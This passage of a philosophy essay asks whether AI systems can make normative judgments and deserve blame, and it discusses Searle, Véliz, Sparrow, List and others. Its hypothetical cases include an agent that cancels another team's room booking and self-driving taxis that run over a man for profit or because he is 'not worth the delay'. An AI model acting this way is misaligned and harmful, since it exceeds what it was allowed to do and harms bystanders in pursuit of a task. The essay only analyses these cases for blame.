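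Véliz's worry survives in a weaker form. A model that has learned from examples may have picked up a stand-in for what matters, such as what people tend to approve of, and the two will differ in some unfamiliar case. This is a good reason to expect the model to make moral mistakes. However, Scanlon, Smith and Talbert blame people for moral mistakes, and the worst of these are often easy to codify. An employer who refuses to hire anyone of a certain race follows a one-line rule. If making a normative judgment required the sensitivity that McDowell describes, this employer would not be making one, and neither would Mr Potter or the psychopath. The codifiability argument might show that a machine would fail the content test for subtle considerations, but the machine could still pass it for crude ones.

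Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument is that there is something wrong with using an autonomous weapon because it would never act for the right reasons, even when it hit the right target. They would still object if the weapon selected a morally inappropriate target only 5% of the time and a human soldier did so 20% of the time. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who can't appreciate moral reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) answers that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal too, and that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason may be preferable to troops who are only likely to act for the right one.

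That reply may help to decide whether to send the weapon or the sociopath into battle, but on that reply the weapon has no reasons, so it has no bad reasons either and is blameless on a judgment-based account. The sociopath is a poor comparison here because he acts for reasons, such as wanting a beer or enjoying a killing, and Talbert blames him for how he weighs them. To show that the weapon differs from him, Purves and his co-authors have to deny that it has any state of taking something as a reason. They mention Scanlon's view that such states are belief-like attitudes and hold that AI cannot have them, so that it fails both the content and guidance tests. Considerations about codifiability don't support this denial, which needs an argument that machines can't have beliefs.

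### Symbols and meaning

The best-known argument of that kind is John Searle's, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). In a passage that Gudmunsen reprints in *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Searle accepts that a machine can think, because he regards human beings as machines that do. He also accepts that people might one day build a thinking machine by duplicating whatever in the brain causes thought. But he denies that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. A program manipulates symbols according to their form, and the symbols have, in Searle's phrase, "only a syntax but no semantics". Any meaning they seem to have is in the minds of the people who write and use the program.

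Searle supported this with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes in reply, and passes them back. If the rulebook is good enough, the people outside will think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, though the man understands none of it. Searle thinks a computer running a program is in the same position. If so, the computer fails the content test, since a symbol that means nothing to it can't be a view about your pain. It also fails the inference test, because it only produces more shapes and draws no conclusions.

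One answer is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work entirely in his head, and would still not understand. Another answer is that the symbols would acquire meaning if cameras and mechanical arms linked them to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the man would merely receive more shapes, some of them from a camera. Neither of Searle's replies is decisive. A man who runs a vast program in his head might be carrying out a process that understands Chinese, much as the cells in his brain carry out processes that none of them understands.

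The underlying disagreement is about what gives any mental state its content. Functionalists think its causes and effects do, so a machine whose states had the right causes and effects would have states with the same content. Searle thinks content also requires the causal powers of the brain, and he leaves it to science to find out which powers these are.

Unlike the codifiability argument, Searle's is compatible with the views of Scanlon, Smith and Talbert, since the psychopath, the commuter and Juliet all have working brains and can mean something by what they say and think. But his argument gives us little to look for. A program could pass every observable version of the five tests and Searle would still deny that it had judged anything. Véliz remarks that interest in the Chinese room has tapered off because people stopped caring whether digital assistants really understand, so long as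 they do as they are told. That attitude is harmless when the task is counting the words in a Shakespeare play, but less satisfactory when we want to know whether a system has slighted someone.

### Whether language models believe anything

Language models have revived the dispute because they learn almost entirely from symbols. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan considers a model that completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi". Shanahan thinks a bare model knows, at most, which words are likely to follow which, not where Burundi is. He thinks nothing counts as having beliefs about the world unless it can update them in the light of evidence from the world, so he denies that such a model passes the revision test.

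This objection is strongest against a model that produces a single continuation and stops. It is weaker against the agent that looks for a meeting room, which consults a calendar, finds that the room is taken, and changes its plan. If someone replies that the other team is meeting a bereaved family, that message becomes part of the text the agent continues from, and may change the plan again. Because the weights stay fixed, the agent may have forgotten all of this by tomorrow, but a person with severe amnesia can also believe something for an hour. Shanahan himself is more willing to speak of belief when a model belongs to a larger system that can check its words against the world.

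Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite side in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that the more sophisticated models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from users' observations that models answer questions and make suggestions, rather than from how the models work. Answering a question well normally takes knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and acting on a suggestion involves intention, so accepting the first description tends to lead to the others. They consider it a fallacy to conclude that a system can't believe anything because it is just a next-word predictor, since what a thing does at one level of description doesn't settle what it does at another.

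Someone who shares Shanahan's doubts will object to the first step, saying that a model produces text that we use as an answer, as a thermometer produces a reading. Cappelen and Dever think the critic must show that everyone's ordinary description is a metaphor. They seem right that saying a model "just" produces text proves nothing. But their own argument is only as good as the connections between its steps, which are generalisations about people. In people, the ability to answer questions comes with much else, and it is an open question whether the same things come with it in a system that acquired the ability so differently.

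Factual beliefs, such as beliefs about Burundi, would not be enough for normative judgment. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* defines moral judgments as being about what is right or good "in a non-reductive sense", and normative judgments need a similar restriction. A model might represent that most people would approve of leaving the other team's reservation alone, and answer accordingly, without taking the reservation as a reason to do anything. This would be a belief about people's opinions rather than a normative judgment. The two are hard to tell apart from answers alone, because they lead to the same answer whenever opinion is right. The difference may show up in what the system does when nobody seems likely to approve or disapprove.

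Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests that having a moral concept might take more than using the word correctly. An agent that can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" should also be able to think "cats are cute" and "dogs are scary", and an agent with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Semler grants that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately and appropriately, but does not commit to the view that they have them. Unlike Searle's requirements, these could be checked, and a failure to meet them would count against the content and inference tests.

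### Pain and moral zombies

Véliz's own argument is that algorithms are not moral agents because they feel nothing. Véliz compares them to the zombies of philosophy of mind, imaginary creatures that are physically just like people and behave like them but have no experiences. Véliz argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent, because moral agents have to act for moral reasons. Doing that requires valuing things, and only beings that feel pleasure and pain can value anything. For a machine that feels nothing, values would be items on a list with numbers for their weights. Himma had argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require consciousness.

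One of Véliz's examples resembles the case of Babila. A woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the reason she gave. It might only be carrying out an instruction. Véliz also doubts that the zombie's goals are its own, because it can't feel approval of them. On this argument, a machine fails the content, guidance and ownership tests because nothing matters to it.

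Semler replies by asking whether each capacity that moral agency is supposed to involve requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a state. Semler accepts that moral agency requires access consciousness, which a zombie would have because it requires only that information is available for reasoning, memory and other uses.

Beliefs don't seem to require feeling. Someone who packs a passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Many desires are similar, since a teacher can want a marker to write on the board without feeling a craving for it. Semler then applies Scanlon's own definition of a reason to an example. Aleks can go home by a quick path on which he will injure a bystander, or by a slower one on which he won't. To recognise the injury as a reason, he has to count it against the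 quick path when he compares the two. Semler sees nothing in this that requires a feeling, even if Aleks has one when he does it.

The hardest case for Semler is understanding pain, because an unfeeling agent seems unable to know about it. Semler answers that we have a third-personal concept of pain as well as a first-personal one. An agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that it disrupts what they are doing, and that causing it is bad, and could work out what to do from this. We think that hurting an octopus is wrong even though we can't imagine what its pain is like. Véliz accepts that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, and that a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth, but thinks that an agent must have felt some pain or pleasure to extend its understanding to the rest. Semler objects that this relies too much on extrapolation. Having been sad doesn't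 mean that someone understands depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does.

Semler's argument shifts the burden of proof to those who think moral understanding requires consciousness, but it doesn't show that a wholly unfeeling agent could understand why pain matters. Nearly all of Semler's examples are of people who lack one experience but have many others, and Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness.

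On the judgment-based account, however, an agent can be blameworthy without understanding why pain matters, as Talbert's psychopath is. Véliz recognizes that psychopaths are a problem for the argument because they are sentient and intelligent. She replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may also be necessary. She agrees with Levy that psychopaths are not full moral agents. The argument is therefore about a kind of agency that Talbert thinks blame does not require, and anyone who used it to exempt machines from blame would have to exempt psychopaths too.

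A different version of the argument would be harder for Talbert to dismiss. On his view, ignorance of the facts excuses, as it does for Levy's rose-picker. Perhaps a machine that has never felt anything is ignorant of a fact too, because it doesn't know what it is doing to you when it hurts you. It would then be closer to the rose-picker than to the psychopath, who knows pain from his own experience. The best reply probably appeals to Semler's third-personal concept. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and if one of them broke your arm to get your wallet, you would hardly excuse him because he had never felt that pain himself. He knows other kinds of suffering, though, so the comparison with a machine is imperfect.

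Smith thinks that people make judgments they are unaware of. When she forgot her friend's birthday, for example, she didn't feel that it was unimportant. Semler distinguishes between a conscious being exercising an ability unconsciously and a being with no consciousness having that ability. Smith's examples are all of the first sort, so they don't refute the demand for consciousness outright. But when Smith looks for the judgment behind a lapse of memory, she considers what the person noticed, remembered and did, and never how it felt. If feeling plays no part in making that particular state a judgment, Véliz has to explain why the person must be able to feel something at other times. One possible explanation is that a tacit judgment counts as a person's own only because the person could become aware of it and care about it, though Smith doesn't require this.

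Gudmunsen objects more generally that people competently ascribe moral agency without knowing who is conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. He concedes that we may well know other people are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to verify. For example, people could identify water long before anyone knew its chemical composition. He therefore restricts his claim to non-human agents, whose consciousness we don't know about. The restricted claim is safer, but it makes the argument weaker because it is much less clear that we are competent at ascribing moral agency to non-human agents.

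Véliz also makes a claim about the revision test that has held up less well than the rest of the argument: "You cannot *persuade* an algorithm to do something through giving it good reasons", since one can only program it one way or another. This fairly described the software Véliz had in mind, which sorts job applicants or finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges. But a language model takes in reasons as text, and what it does next can depend on them. Véliz could still deny that the model is responding to them as reasons, but that denial would now depend entirely on the argument about feeling.

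### Remorse and a life of one's own

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, starts from what it is like to face a moral problem. In his example, Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treating him, his organs could save three people; if they continue, he will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam installs an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice, and sleeps easily. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic decide how to repair his car. Sparrow thinks Brian and Charles are sensible but Adam is shallow, and that Adam can't hand his decision to someone or something else. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision, whoever advised him.

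Sparrow takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita the idea that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. Anyone with the right training could do Brian's calculation for him, whereas a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. The weight of moral advice also depends on who gives it. A sentence that is profound when spoken by someone who has lived through a similar choice can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have no lives that could give their words this weight, and no faces or bodies that would let us tell a wise machine from a foolish one. Sparrow therefore dismisses the idea of teaching ethics to a machine with a collection of texts or of people's responses to dilemmas.

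Much of this concerns moral authority, and it seems largely right about Adam. But people with no moral authority can still treat others with contempt. We would not ask Mr Potter or the psychopath what to do about a father in a coma, but Talbert blames them both.

Sparrow's more relevant claim is that a machine's decisions would not be decisions *for it*, which amounts to saying that a machine fails the ownership test. For a decision to be a machine's own, Sparrow argues, it would have to make sense to say that guilt had blighted the machine's life, or that forgiveness had transformed it. We can call remorse real only if we can tell it from a sham, and with people we do this by seeing it in their faces and conduct, against the background of a life we share with them. No amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether its expressions matched anything within it. Sparrow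 struggles to imagine a machine that would meet this standard, and suspects that if one did, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

Psychopaths feel no remorse, so if owning a decision required remorse, a psychopath's decisions would not be his own, and Scanlon, Smith and Talbert would have to stop blaming him. Sparrow could answer that remorse makes sense for a psychopath even though he doesn't feel it, because he is human and leads the sort of life in which people feel remorse. But this makes his responsibility depend on the kind of creature he is rather than on anything about him, which is the same mistake Levy's Martians made about height.

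A different objection to Sparrow's point about faces and bodies is that, although we usually recognise sincerity through them, we can also judge it by later conduct. If a stranger who cheated you writes to apologise, you may not believe him until he has repaid the money and dealt honestly with other people for a while. Someone could likewise compare what a machine writes with what it does afterwards. Sparrow thinks that doubt would always remain, and this may be true of remorse. But a normative judgment is easier to establish than remorse, because it shows in what an agent weighs and what it ignores.

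A related argument is that machines cannot make normative judgments because they have no emotions. Shoemaker, in a passage that Véliz quotes, says that a being with no emotional investment would find all its options "on an equal footing". Rodogno, whom Semler discusses, thinks that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions, just as a blind woman with a colour-detecting device would miss some of the connections between colours and moods. Semler replies that she could learn that blue tends to calm people, and could work out for herself why red might suggest anger. One reply to Shoemaker is that a chess engine has no emotions but reliably ranks some moves above others, so its options are not on an equal footing. This leaves open whether the engine ranks moves for reasons, but emotion is evidently not the only thing that can make one option stand out.

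The five tests leave out whether anything can go well or badly for a machine, and Sparrow and Véliz may still be right that this matters. If nothing can, the machine risks nothing by disregarding you, and you might find it hard to take the disregard personally. This seems to bear more on what it would mean to blame a machine than on whether the machine has made a judgment.

### Companies as a precedent

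People already attribute views to some things that have no feelings or faces of their own, as when they say that a company thinks a market is too risky or that a government doesn't care what its neighbours want. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) argues that such remarks can be literally true and offer a model for AI systems.

List's argument has two premises. The first is that we can't make sense of what certain organised groups do without treating them as agents with goals. Economists explain firms this way, and international relations scholars explain states this way. The second is that if we can't explain how something behaves without attributing a property to it, we are provisionally justified in thinking that it has the property. We believe in gravity for the same sort of reason. So we are provisionally justified in thinking that some groups are agents. A crowd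 of pedestrians isn't one of them, because treating it as an agent wouldn't explain anything.

List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the second in line with the first. The definition does not specify what an agent is made of. Functionalists call such properties multiply realisable, meaning that different materials can produce them. List counts three kinds of "hardware" for agency: biological in animals, electronic in robots and computer programs, and social in firms and states. He also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence.

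Work by List and Philip Pettit shows why a company's attitudes need not be just those of its managers. A ferry company might have three directors who agree that a ship should sail only if the weather is safe, the crew is rested and the hull is sound. They settle each question by majority vote.

| | Weather safe? | Crew rested? | Hull sound? | Should it sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
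| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each director thinks there is a decisive reason to stay in port, but the company concludes there is none, and the ship sails. If the company has made a normative judgment, nobody in the company shares it.

A real disaster raised a similar puzzle in 1987, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the operator sloppy at every level, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Some philosophers conclude that the company itself was to blame. List thinks that autonomous AI systems could leave the same kind of gap in responsibility, and that in some conditions we might fill it by treating the system as responsible. Such a gap gives us a motive to look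 for another responsible party, but it can't be evidence that there is one, because a landslide can also leave us with nobody to blame.

The precedent weakens the arguments from feeling and from remorse. A ferry company presumably has no conscious experience, and it has no face that could show remorse. Anyone who thinks the company still gave its passengers' safety too little weight has already accepted that something can make a judgment without feeling it. Véliz and Sparrow could refuse to say this about companies, as some philosophers do, but then they would have to treat a very common kind of criticism as a figure of speech.

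The company example does less to answer Searle. As Semler points out, a company isn't conscious, but it contains people who are. The directors in the example understood the words "weather" and "hull" when they voted, and their understanding gives the company's conclusion its meaning. A language model contains nobody who understands anything. Its words come from people who meant something by them, which may be enough to give the words meaning for a reader, but Searle would say they have meaning only for the reader.

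List's conditions for agency are also rather easy to meet. A chess engine represents the board, has something like a goal, and moves accordingly. List says that moral agency requires more than this, and normative judgment also requires more. The ferry company is a plausible case because it has a procedure for weighing the reasons for and against sailing, and acts on the result.

Gudmunsen uses the same comparison with groups to improve on a common defence of moral machines. Defenders of such machines often argue that a moral agent only needs to behave as if it had the right beliefs and intentions. Gudmunsen answers that if inner beliefs and intentions exist beyond the behaviour, they are plausibly what we care about, and a machine without them would be an imitation. He thinks functionalists should instead say that there is only one kind of belief, that anything with states that play the right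 role has beliefs, and that many artificial agents already have some.

This is the most promising version of the positive case, because it explains what would have to be true of a machine for it to make normative judgments without assuming whether any machine meets that condition. List treats our success in interpreting a system as an agent as good evidence that it is one, but he rejects Dennett's view that being an agent consists only in being interpretable as one. When the agent in the meeting-room example cancels the other team's reservation, we can say that it judged their plans to have no weight. We can also say that the model continued a familiar kind of story about a busy assistant, or that its training had rewarded finished tasks. Attributing a judgment is indispensable only if these other explanations fail to predict what the system does when someone changes the wording, the stakes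 or the people affected.

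## Systems that weigh interests or pursue goals without judging

A machine might show disregard for people even if it never judges that anything is a reason. Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that a decision algorithm can have too little concern for some people, and that this shows in how it treats its own possible mistakes. Altehenger and colleagues look instead at what a machine wants and fails to want. Both proposals require less of a machine than the five tests do, so under either one, blame might be fitting for systems that fail those tests.

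### The cost of a mistake

A decision algorithm takes information about a person and returns a decision, such as whether to detain them before trial. Babic and Johnson King deny that these algorithms make normative judgments in the ordinary sense, in which a judgment, like a belief, is an attitude to a proposition. But they also hold, in a footnote that Altehenger and colleagues quote, that the algorithms "can have tendencies to regard certain things as having evaluative significance".

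Babic and Johnson King look for these tendencies in the utility function, which ranks possible results by how good or bad they are. The idea comes partly from the economist Gary Becker, who modelled a prejudiced employer as someone who acts as if hiring members of a certain group carried an extra cost, and partly from Strawson's demand for goodwill. They argue that fairness depends on how much concern a decision-maker has for people in one group relative to people in another, not on the outcomes for each group. On this view, an employer who hires equal numbers from two groups could still be unfair by caring less about one of them.

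An invented example shows how concern of this sort could affect decisions. An algorithm estimates the probability *p* that a defendant will reoffend if released. It can then make two kinds of mistake. If it detains someone who would not have reoffended, that is a false positive, with cost C_FP. If it releases someone who goes on to reoffend, that is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Detaining the defendant has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because 1 − *p* is the chance that detention is a mistake. Releasing him has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Detention is therefore the cheaper option whenever

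*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the algorithm uses different costs for two groups and assesses one man from each. Both men have a 0.6 probability of reoffending.

| | C_FP | C_FN | Threshold | Expected cost of detaining | Expected cost of releasing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man from group A | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Release |
| Man from group B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Detain |

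The second man goes to jail and the first goes home, though the algorithm rates them as equally risky. On Babic and Johnson King's account, the gap between the thresholds shows the algorithm's relative concern for the two groups. The algorithm treats locking up an innocent member of group A as three times as bad as locking up an innocent member of group B. They think resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses to such a lack of concern.

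### What unequal thresholds leave open

Other numbers could have produced the same thresholds. If the algorithm had used 3 and 3 for group B, its threshold for that group would still have been 0.5. It would then have given equal weight to wrongful detention in both groups, but more weight to crimes that members of group B commit after release. If most victims of those crimes also belong to group B, the lower threshold might reflect greater concern for the group. The example also leaves out the social and financial costs of detention that does prevent a crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) includes these costs and weighs them against the benefit of preventing the crime.

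Unequal thresholds can also result from an attempt to be fair. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that if the only aim is to balance crime prevented against the burdens of detention, the best rule uses a single threshold for everyone. If the rule must also satisfy a fairness constraint, such as equal false positive rates across groups, the best rule usually sets different thresholds for groups that differ in risk. A defendant who knew only that his group had the lower threshold could not tell whether the cause was disregard or a fairness constraint.

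Equal costs are ambiguous in a different way, because many programs set the threshold at 0.5 by default. The costs of 1 and 1 for group B therefore might not reflect any view about wrongful detention. Similarly, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue in *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty* that a person who is as uncertain as possible about what morality requires will often act like someone who is indifferent to the moral costs of her beliefs and conduct. The difference matters on the judgment-based account, because only the indifferent person may have taken those costs to have no weight.

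Concern can also influence the estimate itself, before the algorithm applies any threshold. In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* (2019), Babic and Johnson King imagine that you read a reliable study of university employees, which found that 30% of the women were faculty and 70% were administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start work at the local university. They deny that rationality requires you to think she is 70% likely to be an assistant. What you should conclude from evidence depends partly on what you believed beforehand. If a coin lands heads five times and tails three times, someone who began with no view about its bias should put the chance of another head at 0.6, while someone who began with a strong hunch that it favours heads should put it at about two-thirds. Babic and Johnson King argue that how seriously you take possible errors, including the moral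 wrong of misjudging Mary, can properly influence your estimate.

If they are right, the two scores of 0.6 in the bail example may already depend on somebody's view of which mistakes matter. An algorithm could apply the same threshold to everybody, and its estimates could still reflect unequal concern. To find out, we would have to look at how it produced the estimates, not only at who was detained.

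### Tacit judgment or record of priorities

Sometimes we know who decided how much worse one kind of error is than another. An account from the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, describes how Philadelphia's probation department helped researchers build a tool to predict which people on probation would commit serious crimes. The department decided that putting a future offender in a lower-risk category was 2.6 times worse than needlessly supervising a low-risk person intensely. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, officials accepted more false positives because they thought a death resulting from the first mistake mattered more than needless supervision. In the formula above, their ratio would give a threshold of about 0.28.

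The officials made a normative judgment, and someone on probation can ask them to defend it. The tool only applies the ratio they chose. Like the chess engine that counts a queen as nine, it passes the guidance test but cannot assess whether its number is right. If the department had decided that needless supervision was worse than it first thought, someone would have had to change the ratio by hand.

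The origin of the number doesn't alone settle whether it expresses the algorithm's own judgment, since people also get many of their priorities from others. And sometimes no official chose the costs. An algorithm trained to imitate judges' past decisions might learn to detain members of group B more readily, though its designers didn't want this and no single judge had such a policy. The thresholds would then not reflect the designers' priorities, but it wouldn't follow that they express the algorithm's own judgment.

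We would have better evidence of a tacit judgment if the same disregard appeared in many kinds of decision, as Juliet's bias does. If a system gave less weight to members of group B when it set bail, allocated hospital beds and answered complaints, and if its treatment of them shifted somewhat in response to contrary evidence, it would be reasonable to compare it with Juliet. An algorithm that only decides on bail makes no other decisions in which its disregard could appear. Babic and Johnson King's "tendencies" may be enough for a judgment on the thin reading, but on that reading the thermostat also makes judgments. For an algorithm this narrow, it seems more accurate to describe the costs as a record of what other people cared about, or of a pattern in what they did.

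### Two taxi drivers

Altehenger and colleagues are interested in blame without resentment, and in more versatile machines than the decision algorithms Babic and Johnson King discuss. It seems odd at first that Babic and Johnson King defend the harsher response to the simpler system. Babic and Johnson King also hold that Arpaly and Schroeder's desire-based account cannot apply to decision algorithms. Altehenger and colleagues think it applies to some AI systems, and they choose it because they do not want to assume that AI systems have emotions or make normative judgments.

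Their argument starts with a human taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night, driving down a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the street. There is no room to drive around him, and stopping or turning back would cause a significant delay. With his customers deep in conversation and nobody else around, Travis runs the man over.

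Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same main goal. It has learned the same things about traffic rules and regularly monitors its passengers and surroundings. In the same lane, it detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit, and does so.

Altehenger and colleagues take Travis to be blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations. Tesber seems to be just as indifferent, so anyone who would blame only Travis has to point to a relevant difference. One suggested difference is that "indifferent" describes Travis literally but Tesber only metaphorically. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) cites an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which participants agreed that a robot knew harm would occur, and explicitly rejected the idea that it "knew" only in a metaphorical sense. So people can mean such remarks literally, but they might still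 be mistaken, and knowing that something will do harm is not the same as being indifferent to it. Altehenger and colleagues therefore adopt an account of Tesber's indifference, on which it consists in lacking an intrinsic desire for what is right or good.

### Four theories of desire

Tesber can act from a desire for profit only if it can have desires. Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories of what a desire is.

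According to the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The desire is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on a more basic one. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money, so it appears to want profit for its own sake. A critic might object that real beliefs must also influence what someone says, so Tesber has no beliefs, only representations that guide its driving. Altehenger and colleagues answer that this requirement would deny beliefs, and so desires, to most animals, to infants and to some people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their ability to use language.

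Teleofunctionalists add that a desire must have the "proper function" of causing certain behaviour. In animals, evolution or learning gives a state its function. Tesber has no evolutionary past, but Altehenger and colleagues argue that learning or deliberate design can give its states functions too. Otherwise an android that processed information and behaved exactly as a human does would have no desires, which they find unacceptable.

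The third theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold, identifies intrinsic desires with states of a reward-based learning system. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate it with Louis, who is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. If the smile sets off a learning signal in him that strengthens the link between her step and his, he will be more likely to respond the same way next time. On this theory, Louis intrinsically desires that people smile at him because his learning system is disposed to treat smiles as rewards. Tesber would intrinsically desire profit if representing a profit set off a similar signal in its learning system.

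This works for a taxi that keeps learning as it drives, but the reward theory's implications are less clear for a language model whose weights stay fixed after training. Read strictly, the theory requires a learning system that still responds to rewards, so the trained model would have no intrinsic desires, even if training gave it a very strong tendency to complete tasks. A functionalist could still count that tendency as a desire.

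According to the last theory, a desire is a disposition to have feelings, such as pleasure when one gets what one wants. Few people would expect Tesber to feel pleased about a fare. Altehenger and colleagues reply only that nobody yet knows which physical or functional properties produce feelings, so we can't rule out that some AI systems have them. That is not a positive reason to think Tesber has desires, and Véliz would demand one. The case for Tesber's desires therefore depends on the three functionalist theories.

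### Explaining conduct by a missing desire

Tesber must be blameworthy because of a desire it lacks, since there is nothing wrong with its desire for profit. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish between a desire for the complete right, meaning everything morality requires, and desires for parts of it, such as telling the truth or relieving suffering. If utilitarianism were true, for example, someone who wanted above all to maximise happiness would desire the complete right. Tesber has neither a desire for the complete right nor the more modest desire to avoid killing people.

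Lacking a desire makes an agent blameworthy only if the lack explains what the agent did. The lack may not explain the action even if the agent would have acted differently with the desire. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that the crops would not have failed if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would explain a bad harvest by the absence of aliens. The absence of rain does explain it, because the rain could easily have come. Altehenger and colleagues adopt the condition that an absence explains something only if there are nearby possible worlds, meaning ways that things could easily have gone, in which the missing thing is present and makes a difference.

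They think Tesber meets the condition. Its programmers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have acquired one by learning in a different environment. If the desire had been strong enough, Tesber would have stopped or turned around.

The argument can also accommodate systems with better or worse aims than Tesber's. A healthcare robot that relieves suffering out of an intrinsic desire to do so would show some good will. A combat drone whose only intrinsic desire in battle is to kill people, whether or not they are legitimate targets, would show ill will, not merely a lack of good will.

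### Animals and toddlers

Dogs and toddlers have intrinsic desires too, and they presumably lack a desire for what is right. If the desire-based account made them blameworthy for biting someone, many people would take this as a reason to reject it. Altehenger and colleagues reply that biology prevents dogs and toddlers from having a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people. They therefore don't have this desire in any nearby possible world, so its absence doesn't explain the bite. Designers of an AI system face no comparable limit on what they could make it want.

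This reply makes blameworthiness depend on how easily an agent could have been different, which gives strange results. Suppose two taxis behave exactly alike, but an engineer could have added a concern for human life to the first one's software in an afternoon, while the second one's system would have needed rebuilding from scratch. The reply implies that only the first may be blameworthy, although a pedestrian would see hardly any difference in how the two taxis treated him.

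Psychopaths raise a related problem. Altehenger and colleagues consider the worry that Travis might be a psychopath, and point out that many philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. But if a psychopath's constitution prevents him from caring about other people's pain, the reply about dogs seems to excuse him too. They could answer that his brain might easily have developed normally, whereas a dog could not easily have had a human mind. This may be right, but it is hard to see why the psychopath's cruelty should depend on it.

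Altehenger and colleagues also argue that even if dogs and toddlers turned out to be blameworthy, they would be so only in the attributability sense, which does not license punishment or other adverse treatment. They think this makes the result much easier to accept. Smith and Talbert could not make this argument, because they recognise only one kind of moral responsibility. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges 2024) separately argues that it is useful to direct the mild, attributability kind of blame at machines.

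So Smith and Talbert need a condition that excludes the dog at the start, and they get one by requiring an evaluative judgment. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines free will as the capacity for intentional agency, for choice between alternatives and for causal control over the resulting actions. It holds that animals can have the agency needed for free will, but largely lack the capacity to bear moral responsibility. The same might be true of a taxi that pursues a goal and chooses between routes.

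### The taxi on the judgment-based account

Travis is easy to blame on either account. He knows a man is in the road and what will happen if he drives on. By Talbert's reasoning, Travis's conduct expresses the judgment that the man's life is no reason to accept a delay.

Tesber's case depends on how much we require of a judgment. It has inferred that running the man over is efficient, and it acts on that inference. On the thin reading, it treats the delay as a reason against stopping and the man's life as no reason to stop, so it makes an objectionable normative judgment and is blameworthy. The other tests are harder for Tesber to meet. It can learn better ways to make money, but it can't reconsider whether money is all that matters. And it would give weight to a passenger's plea to stop only if the plea threatened the fare.

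In this respect Tesber resembles Psychlops, the creature that cares only about flavour. Tesber is cleverer and, like the psychopath who robs a shop, can take its victim into account for some purposes. It would presumably stop, for example, if witnesses made killing him unprofitable. But its reasoning lacks the breadth and depth that Talbert requires, so he would have the same grounds for excluding it as for excluding Psychlops. Tesber is still blameworthy on the desire-based account, which requires only a desire for profit and the absence of a desire that Tesber could easily have had.

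The two accounts can also give different verdicts about people. The father whose illness has left him unable to take an interest in his children appears to lack an intrinsic desire for their welfare. If he neglects them because he lacks that desire, the desire-based account seems to count this against him. On the judgment-based account he is not blameworthy, because he still thinks that they matter.

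The verdicts on a different machine could be the reverse of those on Tesber. Suppose a language model with fixed weights is driving the taxi. It can discuss what people owe to strangers, compare the man's life with the fare, and change its plan when a passenger gives it a good reason. It writes that the man is not worth the delay, and drives on. On a strict reading of the reward theory, this model has no intrinsic desires, so it has none that could make sense of its action in the way Arpaly and Schroeder require. It could still be blameworthy on the judgment-based account, if the sentence recorded a judgment the model had made and the model drove on because of that judgment.

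## Evidence on whether language models hold and act on moral judgments

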